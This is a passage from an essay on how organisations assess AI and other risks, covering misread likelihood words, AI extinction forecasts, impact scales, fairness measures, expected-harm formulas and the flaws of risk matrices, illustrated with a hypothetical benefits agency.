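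Dangers that nobody has foreseen are a harder case. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend including an "ample buffer" for them in the assessed risk. No evidence can show how large the buffer should be, because nobody knows which dangers it must cover. An assessor who fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm will make the buffer larger, and the extra will appear in the result as part of the risk.

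### How people read "very unlikely"

ISO allows assessors to express likelihood in words, and many organisations do. The IPCC tried to make such words precise by giving each a numerical meaning. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" one below 10 per cent.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understood these words as the IPCC intended. They recruited 223 volunteers, 60 per cent of them students, from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and used a slider to show what probability they thought the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second group could look at the IPCC's table of meanings whenever they wanted. The other two groups saw sentences with a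 numerical range next to each term. One of these groups saw the IPCC's wide ranges, and the other saw narrower ones.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

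Among volunteers who read sentences without numbers, 53 per cent of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges, even though about half of these volunteers could consult the table. Among those who read sentences with numbers, 41 per cent of best estimates fell outside the ranges. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent.

The results for the "unlikely" terms need some caution, because Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to get enough examples. This produced some awkward double negatives, such as one about how unlikely it was that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Later work also suggests that the problem isn't limited to Illinois. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, studied 25 samples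 of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70 per cent, and that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' were.

One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, told Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) that he saw no reason to change the terms, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections isn't very reassuring, since people who misread "very likely" usually don't realise it.

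Most of this is miscommunication and has little to do with values. In the Illinois experiment, people's concern about the environment was not consistently related to how they read the terms. But Budescu and colleagues cite earlier research by Patt and Schrag, who found that people interpret probability words differently depending on how severe the event is. If assessors do the same, their likelihood ratings will include some of the severity, and a risk matrix will count it twice.

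Misreading a likelihood term can also lead a reader to act against her own value judgement. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a system is unsafe and writes "very unlikely". The official who reads it considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she should approve any system with less than a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. If she takes the words to mean 33 per cent, as the median volunteer did, she will reject this one. Writing "very unlikely (about 5 per cent)" would prevent this. Budescu similarly suggested at an IPCC meeting in 2016 that authors print a range next to each term and narrow it when the evidence allows.

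### When there is no agreed probability

So far the engineers have had a probability to report, even if they reported it badly. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, argues in *Keep it complex* (2010) that this is only one of four situations, and that advisers are under pressure to treat the other three like this one. He sorts the situations by how well people know the possible outcomes and how well they know the probabilities.

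*Risk*, in Stirling's narrow sense, means that people understand both the possible outcomes and their probabilities well. The benefits agency might be in this position if it had used the same software on similar claims for ten years. Under *uncertainty*, people know what could happen but have no good basis for probabilities, as when the agency installs a new model just after the benefit rules have changed. Under *ambiguity*, they disagree about the outcomes, as did the reviewers with 20 disputed refusals and the pathologists who voted on tumours. More data would not necessarily have helped either group. *Ignorance* means that people can't list what might happen.

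A single likelihood rating doesn't show which of these situations the agency is in. An official who reads "medium" can't tell whether it comes from ten years of records or from a guess. A later section covers decision rules for people who don't know the probabilities, but officials can use these rules only if someone tells them that the probabilities are missing.

The sharpest dispute of this kind is about whether AI will cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on forecasts of this risk. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with a record of thousands of small impacts. Nobody has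 a comparable model of AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement.

These judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and a quarter of them put it at 12 per cent or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

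A forecaster's record can't show whose estimate of extinction risk is right. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that probabilities can be checked over many events. If a weather forecaster is good, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance. There is no such series of events for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. With one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart, so a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent record.

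Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who has defended the practice. They object to using these particular numbers to justify restrictions on AI, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they discuss at length why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but leave aside why forecasters might underestimate it. Placing the burden there is a defensible political principle, but it is also a decision about which error to guard against, the kind of decision Rudner described. A reader commenting on the essay added that if the forecasts are so unreliable, they can't show that restrictions are unnecessary either.

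Wisakanto and colleagues, who don't discuss the tournament, defend rough numbers on more practical grounds. They argue that current assessments of AI often rest on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. An assessor who has to choose a band and explain the choice at least gives critics something specific to dispute. This is a good reason to write estimates down, though a band covering a factor of ten would be far too narrow to contain the disagreement in the tournament.

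How much this disagreement matters depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If acting would prevent the catastrophe, the threshold formula gives different decisions for the two medians, 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent, only when a miss is between about 32 and 262 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range neither median justifies acting, and above it both do. Some people think extinction is worse than almost anything else because it would also prevent all future lives. For them M is so large that even the superforecasters' figure is far above the threshold, so it makes little difference which forecast they believe. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because the stakes are infinite.

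## What does an impact scale count, and what does it leave out?

System B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing everyone, but that probability doesn't measure how bad the outcome would be. For that, the agency needs an impact score, which the official usually sees as a number from one to five. To produce the score, the agency's staff have to choose which consequences to count and how to measure each one, then put the results on one scale so that they can compare a refused claim with a leaked medical record.

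### Choosing the consequences

Disputes about which consequences to count are usually hard to see, because the only visible result is a category missing from a form. The revision of NIST's AI RMF is an exception. In July 2025 the White House gave an instruction to cut misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, and cited free speech as its reason. It wanted federal AI policy not to interfere with people's expression, and the AI systems that agencies buy to reflect the truth instead of "social engineering agendas".

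Critics object that the harms can still occur after the words for them are removed from a framework. A framework is most useful to people who don't already know what to look for, and someone working through it line by line will probably miss a harm it doesn't list.

The free-speech argument is strongest for misinformation. To count false statements as a harm, an assessor has to decide what is false, and governments have often abused that power. The argument is much weaker for climate change, because a company can record how much electricity its data centre uses without restricting anyone's speech. Diversity in the 2023 text is mostly a recommendation about who does the assessment. The agency could still record System C's refusals under "harmful bias", which the White House did not tell NIST to remove.

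In August 2026 NIST still described the revised version as in progress. The framework is voluntary, so organisations can still choose what to count, and the revision will matter most to those that never think of adding to the list.

### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

People can agree to count a harm and still disagree about how to measure it, even when the harm is death. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (Slovic, 1999) discusses this problem. An analyst studying a chemical plant can report deaths per million people in the country, deaths per million people living nearby, deaths per ton of product, or years of life lost. The plant may look very safe by the national figure but very dangerous by the local one.

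Counting years of life lost gives more weight to the deaths of young people. Suppose a heatwave kills ten people who each had six years left, and a coach crash kills two who each had sixty. The heatwave is five times as bad if we count deaths, but the crash is twice as bad if we count years. National Academies Press' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* explains that a single summary number can dissatisfy people who want to consider different kinds of death separately, for instance because they think some people deserve special protection.

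Slovic's best example is American coal mining between 1950 and 1970. The numbers of deaths and miners below come from *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, the official record of the US mine safety regulator, MSHA. The output figures are approximate.

| | 1950 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 |
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 |
| Coal mined (million tons) | about 560 | about 613 |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 |
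| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.80 |

Between 1950 and 1970, coal mining deaths fell by 63 per cent per ton of coal but rose by 35 per cent per miner. Both figures are correct. By 1970 the country needed far fewer miners, and each produced more than three and a half times as much coal as in 1950. Deaths per ton equal deaths per miner divided by tons per miner, so they fell even though the job became more dangerous.

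One bad explosion can distort the figure for a single year, but the death rate also rose between five-year periods, from 1.44 per 1,000 miners a year in 1950–54 to 1.76 in 1966–70.

Slovic took the example from the risk analysts Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson, who thought the right measure depended on who was asking. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to look at deaths per ton, while a union leader has reason to look at deaths per miner.

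An agency could face the same problem with software. Suppose it now checks each claim once a year and wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000. A new system wrongly refuses only 1 in 4,000, but it is so cheap that the agency checks every claim monthly. The supplier would naturally advertise that the error rate per decision has fallen by three quarters, but a claimant's chance of a wrongful refusal during the year has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000.

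Slovic's claim that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed" is a little stronger than the coal case supports. People choose the measure, and their choice can reverse the conclusion, but whether deaths per miner went up is a matter of fact.

### Measuring a right

Deaths are much easier to count than violations of privacy or dignity. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022; journal version 2024), Orwat, Bareis and colleagues examined this problem in the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. They argue that regulators have to make value judgements throughout the process, when they decide which rights to include, what each one means, whether to quantify it, how to settle conflicts between rights, and how much risk to accept.

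The main difficulty is what Orwat and colleagues call normative ambiguity. People who all support a right to privacy can still disagree about what it protects. Engineers often measure privacy as anonymity. A common measure, *k*-anonymity, requires every record in a dataset to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. The benefits agency achieves 10-anonymity if it publishes its records so that every claimant matches at least nine others in age, district and type of claim.

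German constitutional law protects more than this. It recognises a right to "informational self-determination", which on one reading includes people's freedom to develop their own identity and to use digital services without fear of what someone might do with their data. Suppose a claimant stops writing to a friend about her illness because she knows the agency's software reads her messages. She has lost some of that freedom, but the agency's anonymity score is still 10.

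Dignity is even harder to assess. A principle that German lawyers call the object formula forbids treating a person as a mere object for achieving someone else's goals. Orwat and colleagues know of no worked-out test for whether an AI system does this. They cite a Finnish case about automated credit decisions, in which a tribunal found that statistics about other people were an inadequate basis for judging an individual applicant's creditworthiness. Better statistics would not fully answer this objection, because they would still describe other people.

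Several of their objections to measuring rights apply only to measuring them badly. Numbers can look more objective than they are. Assessors may neglect whatever has no number, such as biases that appear only when staff start using a system. Private companies hold much of the relevant data, so outsiders can't check the results. An organisation could reduce all of these problems by using several measures, publishing its assumptions and giving outsiders access.

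Even with all these improvements, a score, like the three out of five for privacy impact, would still suggest that an organisation may violate a right up to a point. Orwat and colleagues see fundamental rights as moral boundaries that governments may cross only in narrow circumstances. They would not balance some rights, like dignity, against anything.

Courts do balance most other rights, as Orwat and colleagues acknowledge. But when European judges decide whether a government may restrict a right, they consider not only how serious the restriction is but also whether it serves a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary, and whether a less intrusive method would work. An impact score measures only seriousness. If the agency could detect fraud equally well without reading anyone's messages, reading them would be unjustified even if every assessor rated the impact at one out of five.

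### Two measures of fairness

Fairness might seem easier to measure because anyone can compare a system's errors across groups. Suppose a system screens 1,000 claims from each of two groups, X and Y.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 800 | 900 |
| Invalid claims | 200 | 100 |
| Invalid claims refused | 160 | 80 |
| Valid claims refused | 40 | 45 |
| Chance that a valid claim is refused | 40/800 = 5% | 45/900 = 5% |
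| Chance that a refusal is wrong | 40/200 = 20% | 45/125 = 36% |

The system is fair if fairness means that people with valid claims are equally likely to be refused in both groups, but it is unfair to group Y if fairness means that refusals are equally reliable, because more than a third of the refusals in Y are wrong.

The agency could try to fix this by cutting the wrongful refusals in Group Y from 45 to 20, while still catching 80 invalid claims. In each group, 20 per cent of refusals would then be wrong. But 2.2 per cent of valid claims would be refused in Y and still 5 per cent in X, so people in X would now have a complaint.

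A formula shows why the problem keeps coming back. Let *p* be the share of a group's claims that are invalid, *c* the share of those that the system catches, and *w* the share of refusals that are wrong. For every correct refusal there are *w*/(1 − *w*) wrong ones. Correct refusals make up *c* × *p* of all claims, and valid claims make up 1 − *p*. So:

chance that a valid claim is refused = *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × *w*/(1 − *w*)

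If the groups have the same *c* and *w* but different *p*, the left-hand side must also differ, unless the system catches nothing or never wrongly refuses anyone. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in a study of software that predicts reoffending. More accurate software would narrow the gap, but the agency would still have to decide which kind of equality it wanted.

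A third measure, demographic parity, compares how often each group is refused overall. The original system refuses 20 per cent of X and 12.5 per cent of Y, so by this measure it is unfair to X. The same decisions are fair to both groups, unfair to Y or unfair to X, depending on the measure.

This is why Orwat and colleagues, like Kaminski, regard the choice of a fairness measure as a choice between ideas of justice. They worry about regulators making a single choice for every sector. For example, equality of opportunity may be the right idea for schools and jobs, while equal legal status matters more in elections. They also point out that using these measures assumes that software should be making the decisions. Equal error rates also don't eliminate errors. In the example, a system that passes the test of equal treatment for valid claims still refuses 85 people with valid claims.

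### One scale for every harm

Once the staff have a measure for each harm, they still have to compare the harms. Social scientists call this *commensuration*, which means putting unlike things on a common measure. In October 2026 NIST published a draft guide to doing this for an organisation's technology risks, including cybersecurity, supply chains and AI. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the guide helps organisations express these risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can divide resources between them.

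That is a sensible aim for an executive with one budget. But the scale, like ISO's definition of risk, is written from the organisation's point of view, so a wrongful refusal counts only to the extent that it affects the agency's finances, mission or reputation.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 people who work on AI risk to rate 24 kinds of risk on a scale that covers harm to society. The scale has five levels and ten areas of harm. They adapted it from earlier work, including a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The table shows part of the scale, slightly shortened.

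| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, minor | injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | breach affecting up to 1,000 people | clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | breach affecting up to 1 million people | widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4, severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | breach affecting over 1 million people, up to societal collapse of privacy | systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
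| 5, catastrophic | over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | total surveillance state | systemic oppression at global scale |

If we assume that each level contains harms of similar size, we can calculate what a life is worth on this scale. Catastrophe begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. The "severe" level ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. The "substantial" level ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. The scale also equates those 99 casualties with a privacy breach affecting a million people, so one casualty counts as much as a breach of about 10,000 people's personal data.

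The implied value of a life falls by 99 per cent between the "substantial" and "severe" levels, then rises somewhat at the catastrophic level. Few people would choose these values deliberately. US regulators generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million in cost-benefit analyses of rules. At that price, a million deaths would equal more than $10 trillion, a hundred times the survey's financial threshold.

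However, a threshold of the form "this or that" does not have to imply that the two things are equally bad. An airline may charge extra for a suitcase that weighs over 23 kilograms or measures over 158 centimetres, without believing that a kilogram is worth about seven centimetres. It has a separate reason for each limit. Similarly, a government might want to know about any event that kills a million people and any event that costs $100 billion, because both would need a national response.

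Equating deaths with sums of money matters when people use the levels to rank risks. Suppose one risk has a 15 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion loss without killing anyone, and another has a 12 per cent chance of killing a million people. If the scale calls both outcomes "catastrophic", a table that ranks catastrophic risks by probability puts the financial risk first. A minister who funds the top of the table first treats a million deaths as no worse than a $100 billion loss, whatever the people who wrote the scale intended.

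Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths, rather than one million. They also raised the threshold for a financial catastrophe from $10 billion in an early version to $100 billion, after trials showed that some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. But they left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level.

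The scale separates the three benefits systems better than expected harm did. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs a claimant $2,000. System A costs its claimants $400,000 a year, a "minor" financial loss. System B usually costs them nothing, but its disaster would cost $400 million, which is "severe". System C causes the same financial loss as A, so an assessor has to turn to the column on differential treatment. Whether she calls C minor or substantial depends on whether she thinks its discrimination is "systemic" or "institutionalised", and the scale gives no number for deciding which. Two assessors could agree on everything System C does and still easily disagree about that.

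### What the experts reported

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

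Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With safeguards, this fell to about 12 per cent. Five risks remained above 10 per cent, and all 24 remained at 5 per cent or more. The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for reducing the risks.

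Some of these figures are relevant to the dispute over NIST's framework. The experts put false information among the five most severe risks and gave it a 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody adds safeguards. Environmental harm, which includes the carbon footprint of AI hardware, was one of five risks for which that chance stayed above 10 per cent even with safeguards. An organisation that drops misinformation and climate change from its assessment would be leaving out subjects that these specialists consider very serious.

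One reason to treat the percentages cautiously is that some experts nominated themselves for the survey, and people who volunteer to rate AI risks may be more worried about them than other experts are. Specialists also tend to rate extreme events as more likely than skilled forecasters do, as in the extinction tournament. The estimates also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In earlier forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Readers who don't know that the definitions differ might think the two groups disagree far more than they do.

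The survey also doesn't show which harms the experts had in mind, because they gave one set of percentages for each risk, covering all ten areas of harm together. An expert thinking mainly about money and one thinking mainly about democracy could both give the concentration of power 18 per cent for unrelated reasons. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts focused on financial harm because it was easier to quantify.

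When a scale has no category for a harm, ratings of that harm can mislead. The list of 24 risks included the welfare of AI systems, in case some turn out to be sentient. None of the ten areas covered harm to an AI system, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left these results out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. A company using a similar scale might record the low score without that warning.

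The researchers also asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most, without using the scale. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it had ranked only twentieth for severity. One possible reason is that experts worry more about risks outside their own field. Another, which Saeri and colleagues also mention, is that people care about some things the scale doesn't fully capture. For example, it has no obvious column for becoming dependent on a machine for company or for making decisions.

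### Why measure at all?

The best argument for numbers is that organisations trade harms against each other whether or not they write anything down. Suppose the benefits agency has $1 million left in its budget. It can either hire caseworkers, who would prevent 150 wrongful refusals, or improve its security, which would prevent a leak of 30,000 medical records. If it hires the caseworkers, it has treated one wrongful refusal as at least as bad as 200 leaked records, and if it improves security, it has treated one refusal as no worse than 200 leaked records.

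If an agency publishes this figure, people can dispute it. A patients' group might say that a leaked psychiatric record is far worse than a late payment, and claimants who have lost their homes might say the opposite. Without the figure, both groups could only dispute the agency's claim that it had "carefully considered all relevant impacts".

Orwat and colleagues accept that numbers have practical advantages. Regulators can set limits and inspect systems against them, and developers can compare designs and monitor a system throughout its use. Numbers also help protect the rights that Orwat and colleagues don't want reduced to numbers. The agency would have to count refusals by group to discover that System C refuses only members of one minority. It can do so and still treat any amount of deliberate discrimination as unacceptable.

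It could therefore start by ruling out some options, such as reading private messages or keeping System C once it knows whom the system refuses, and then use numbers to choose among the rest. This keeps rights from being traded off against other quantities, although people will disagree about what to rule out.

The agency could also show each kind of harm separately before combining them. This would have been hard for Saeri and colleagues, because an expert who rated all 24 risks in both scenarios already had to give 48 sets of percentages, and rating the ten areas of harm separately would have made it 480. The benefits agency has only three systems to compare, so it could put refusals, financial losses, privacy and unequal treatment in four columns on one page and let the official see which harms contribute to each score.

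## What is assumed when likelihood is multiplied by impact?

The benefits agency has a likelihood and an impact for each way its systems could fail. It has to combine the two before it can compare the systems or check them against its tolerance, and the usual way is to multiply. System A wrongly refuses 200 people every year, and System B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wrongly refusing all 200,000 people, so multiplying gives an expected 200 wrongful refusals a year for both. An official who therefore treats the systems as equally risky is judging, even if she doesn't mean to, that a rare disaster is no worse than a steady harm with the same expected number of refusals.

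### The formula in use

Researchers still define AI risk this way. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a model that keeps estimating the risk of an AI system while people use it. They define risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period:

R = the sum, over every possible outcome ω, of L(ω) × p(ω)

Here p(ω) is the probability of an outcome and L(ω) is a number for how much harm it does.

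Others break the probability into parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often someone starts a harmful chain of events by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the size of the harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar formula to work out common limits for AI companies. If criminals attempt 1,000 cyberattacks each year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $5 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm becomes $225 million, so the model adds $125 million.

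Anterola and colleagues don't use expected harm for every risk. They found too little evidence to set a numerical limit for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they propose watching the pace of AI progress instead, because such automation isn't tied to one path to harm.

Safety standards specify only "some combination" of severity and likelihood, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) lists several combinations, including a simple average and a formula that gives extra weight to severity. The choice can change how risks rank. On scales from 0 to 1, one risk might have a likelihood of 0.8 and a severity of 0.2, and another a likelihood of 0.3 and a severity of 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.16 and 0.15, so the more likely risk ranks first. Squaring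 the severity before multiplying gives 0.032 and 0.075, so the more severe risk ranks first.

### What the formula assumes

Expected harm depends only on outcomes. If two systems each wrongly refuse 200 people, their expected harm is the same even if one refuses people by mistake and the other targets people who complained to a newspaper. An analyst can account for this difference by counting a retaliatory refusal as a worse outcome than a mistaken one, but only if somebody thinks to do so and can say how much worse it is.

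Multiplying likelihood by impact also assumes that harms add up. In the benefits example, refusing 200,000 people counts as 1,000 times as bad as refusing 200. That could be too low, because a family that loses its payment can often borrow from relatives, but not if the relatives lost theirs on the same day. It could also be too high, because a failure on that scale would make the news and the government might pay everyone within a week, while System A's 200 claimants wait months for an appeal. Anterola and colleagues make the same assumption in their main calculations, which hold the harm per successful attack fixed. Attacks on two neighbouring hospitals then count as twice as harmful as an attack on one, even if each hospital would have taken the other's patients.

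The most disputed assumption is that a certain loss is as bad as a gamble with the same average loss. An official who ranks systems by expected harm should have no preference between A and B. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, considers expected value insufficient for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives more weight to the extremes. She also wants analysts to keep the decision-maker's preferences out of the analysis and bring them in afterwards. An analyst who reports only "200" makes that impossible, because the official can't tell whether the figure describes A or B. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, similarly object that reducing a system's risks to a single value hides the difference between frequent small harms and rare large ones.

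Analysts can fix part of this problem by changing how they report risk. Murray and colleagues want their method to support statements such as "an X per cent chance of more than $Y in damage". The agency could likewise report that System B has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of refusing more than 200 people, and that System A has none.

A common argument for using the average is that luck evens out in the long run, which is how insurers stay in business. For System B, even a thousand years is too short for that. Over that time, System A would wrongly refuse 200,000 people, while System B would have a 37 per cent chance of wrongly refusing nobody and a 26 per cent chance of at least two disasters, with 400,000 wrongful refusals or more. A government that runs thousands of unrelated systems could rely on averages much sooner, but not if the systems all use the same AI model and might fail together.

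### Multiplying boxes instead of numbers

Many organisations never calculate expected harm. They put each risk in a likelihood band and an impact band, then multiply the numbers of the bands. Suppose the agency uses these:

| Band | Likelihood | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1% | under 10 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | 100 to 1,000 |

A fault with a 9 per cent chance of harming 90 people has an expected harm of 8.1 people and scores 2 × 2 = 4. Another, with an 11 per cent chance of harming 11 people, has an expected harm of 1.21 people but scores 3 × 2 = 6. An agency that starts with the highest score would fix the second fault first, although its expected harm is about a seventh of the first's.

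*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that risk matrices can produce reversals like this one. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. The bands above illustrate why, since the middle cell of the grid covers expected harms from 0.1 to 10 people, a hundredfold range, and everything in it scores 4.

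Moving the boundaries doesn't solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why with a graph of probability against impact. Risks with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a larger impact needs a smaller probability to give the same product. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow these curves.

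Cox then asked whether a matrix could still meet three conditions. Every red risk should be larger than every green one, and a small change should not move a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should also share a colour, at least at the extremes. A three-by-three matrix with equal bands meets these conditions only if the lowest row and the left-hand column are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow.

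Even that matrix misplaces some risks. A 30 per cent chance of 95 per cent of the maximum harm is green, while a 35 per cent chance of 35 per cent of the maximum is yellow, although the expected harm is more than twice as large for the green risk. System B would also be green, because its probability is in the lowest row, where every cell is green however large the disaster.

Matrices do worst when the most severe hazards are also the rarest, which is common because people work hardest to prevent severe ones. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides both scales at 0.5, and likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is low on both scales, so it is rated low, and its expected harm is 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.15 and a severity of 0.6 is high on one scale, so it is rated medium, but its expected harm is 0.09. In this example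 every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so an official would set priorities better at random than by following the matrix.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this effect in Canadian data on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, though the low category included risks that differed a thousandfold. They found reversals only after adding four invented data points that followed the general trend. They concluded that officials should not abandon matrices entirely, but should use them to inform decisions, not to determine them.

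Their "correct" ranking also depends on how severe they judged each virus to be. They rated HIV as 1,000 times as severe as Epstein–Barr virus, which causes glandular fever, and recorded Epstein–Barr as 900,000 times as common in donors. Epstein–Barr therefore has 900 times the expected harm. Someone who thinks HIV is a million times as severe would rank HIV higher, and the blood data can't show which severity rating is right.

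Critics of risk matrices usually assume that expected harm is the correct measure of risk, and fault a matrix for ranking risks differently. This assumption hardly matters for the two faults at the agency, because a 9 per cent chance of harming 90 people is worse than an 11 per cent chance of harming 11 on almost any view. It matters more in an example from Cox that Krisper (2021) retells in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military matrix rates the ten-pound spill higher, although the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. That rating is wrong if damage is proportional to the weight of fuel spilled, but it may be right if a stream can absorb an ounce at a time while ten pounds at once would kill the fish.

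Krisper also objects that the numbers on the bands are only labels. Multiplying "high" by "moderate" is meaningless, and writing 3 and 2 instead doesn't change that. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe such a scheme at the chip maker NVIDIA, which scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for likelihood, severity and observability. A high probability counts as four times a very low one. If "very low" meant 1 in 10,000 and "high" meant 1 in 2, the real ratio would be 5,000. The severity rating covers how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, but not how many people it affects. In a sample entry, disinformation scores 49, which no combination of the listed ratings can produce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such schemes, gave this one zero on whether it has a precisely defined method of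 modelling risk.

Multiplying labels distorts how risks compare with one another, as well as the exact quantity of each risk. Simkin and colleagues argue that the comparison matters more than the exact quantity.

### Giving more weight to the worst case

In standard expected utility theory, a decision depends on how good each outcome is (its utility) and how probable it is. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may care about more than the resulting average. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) summarises her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility. It adds the person's attitude to risk, which she represents with a function r.

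To use her formula, list the outcomes from worst to best. The worst is guaranteed, in the sense that things can't turn out any worse. Each step up is an improvement that the person might get, and r determines how much a chance of getting it counts:

value = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and p₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as u₂. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50 per cent chance gets a weight of one quarter instead of one half, so the person tends to favour guaranteed outcomes.

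Buchak gives the example of someone choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up that might fail. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, so it ranks slightly higher under the standard theory. With the risk function r(p) = p², its value falls to 3.10, well below that of the stable job.

Now suppose the utility of each benefits system is minus the number of wrongful refusals. System B's worst outcome is −200,000, and there is a 0.999 chance of improving on it by 200,000:

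B = −200,000 + 0.999² × 200,000 ≈ −400

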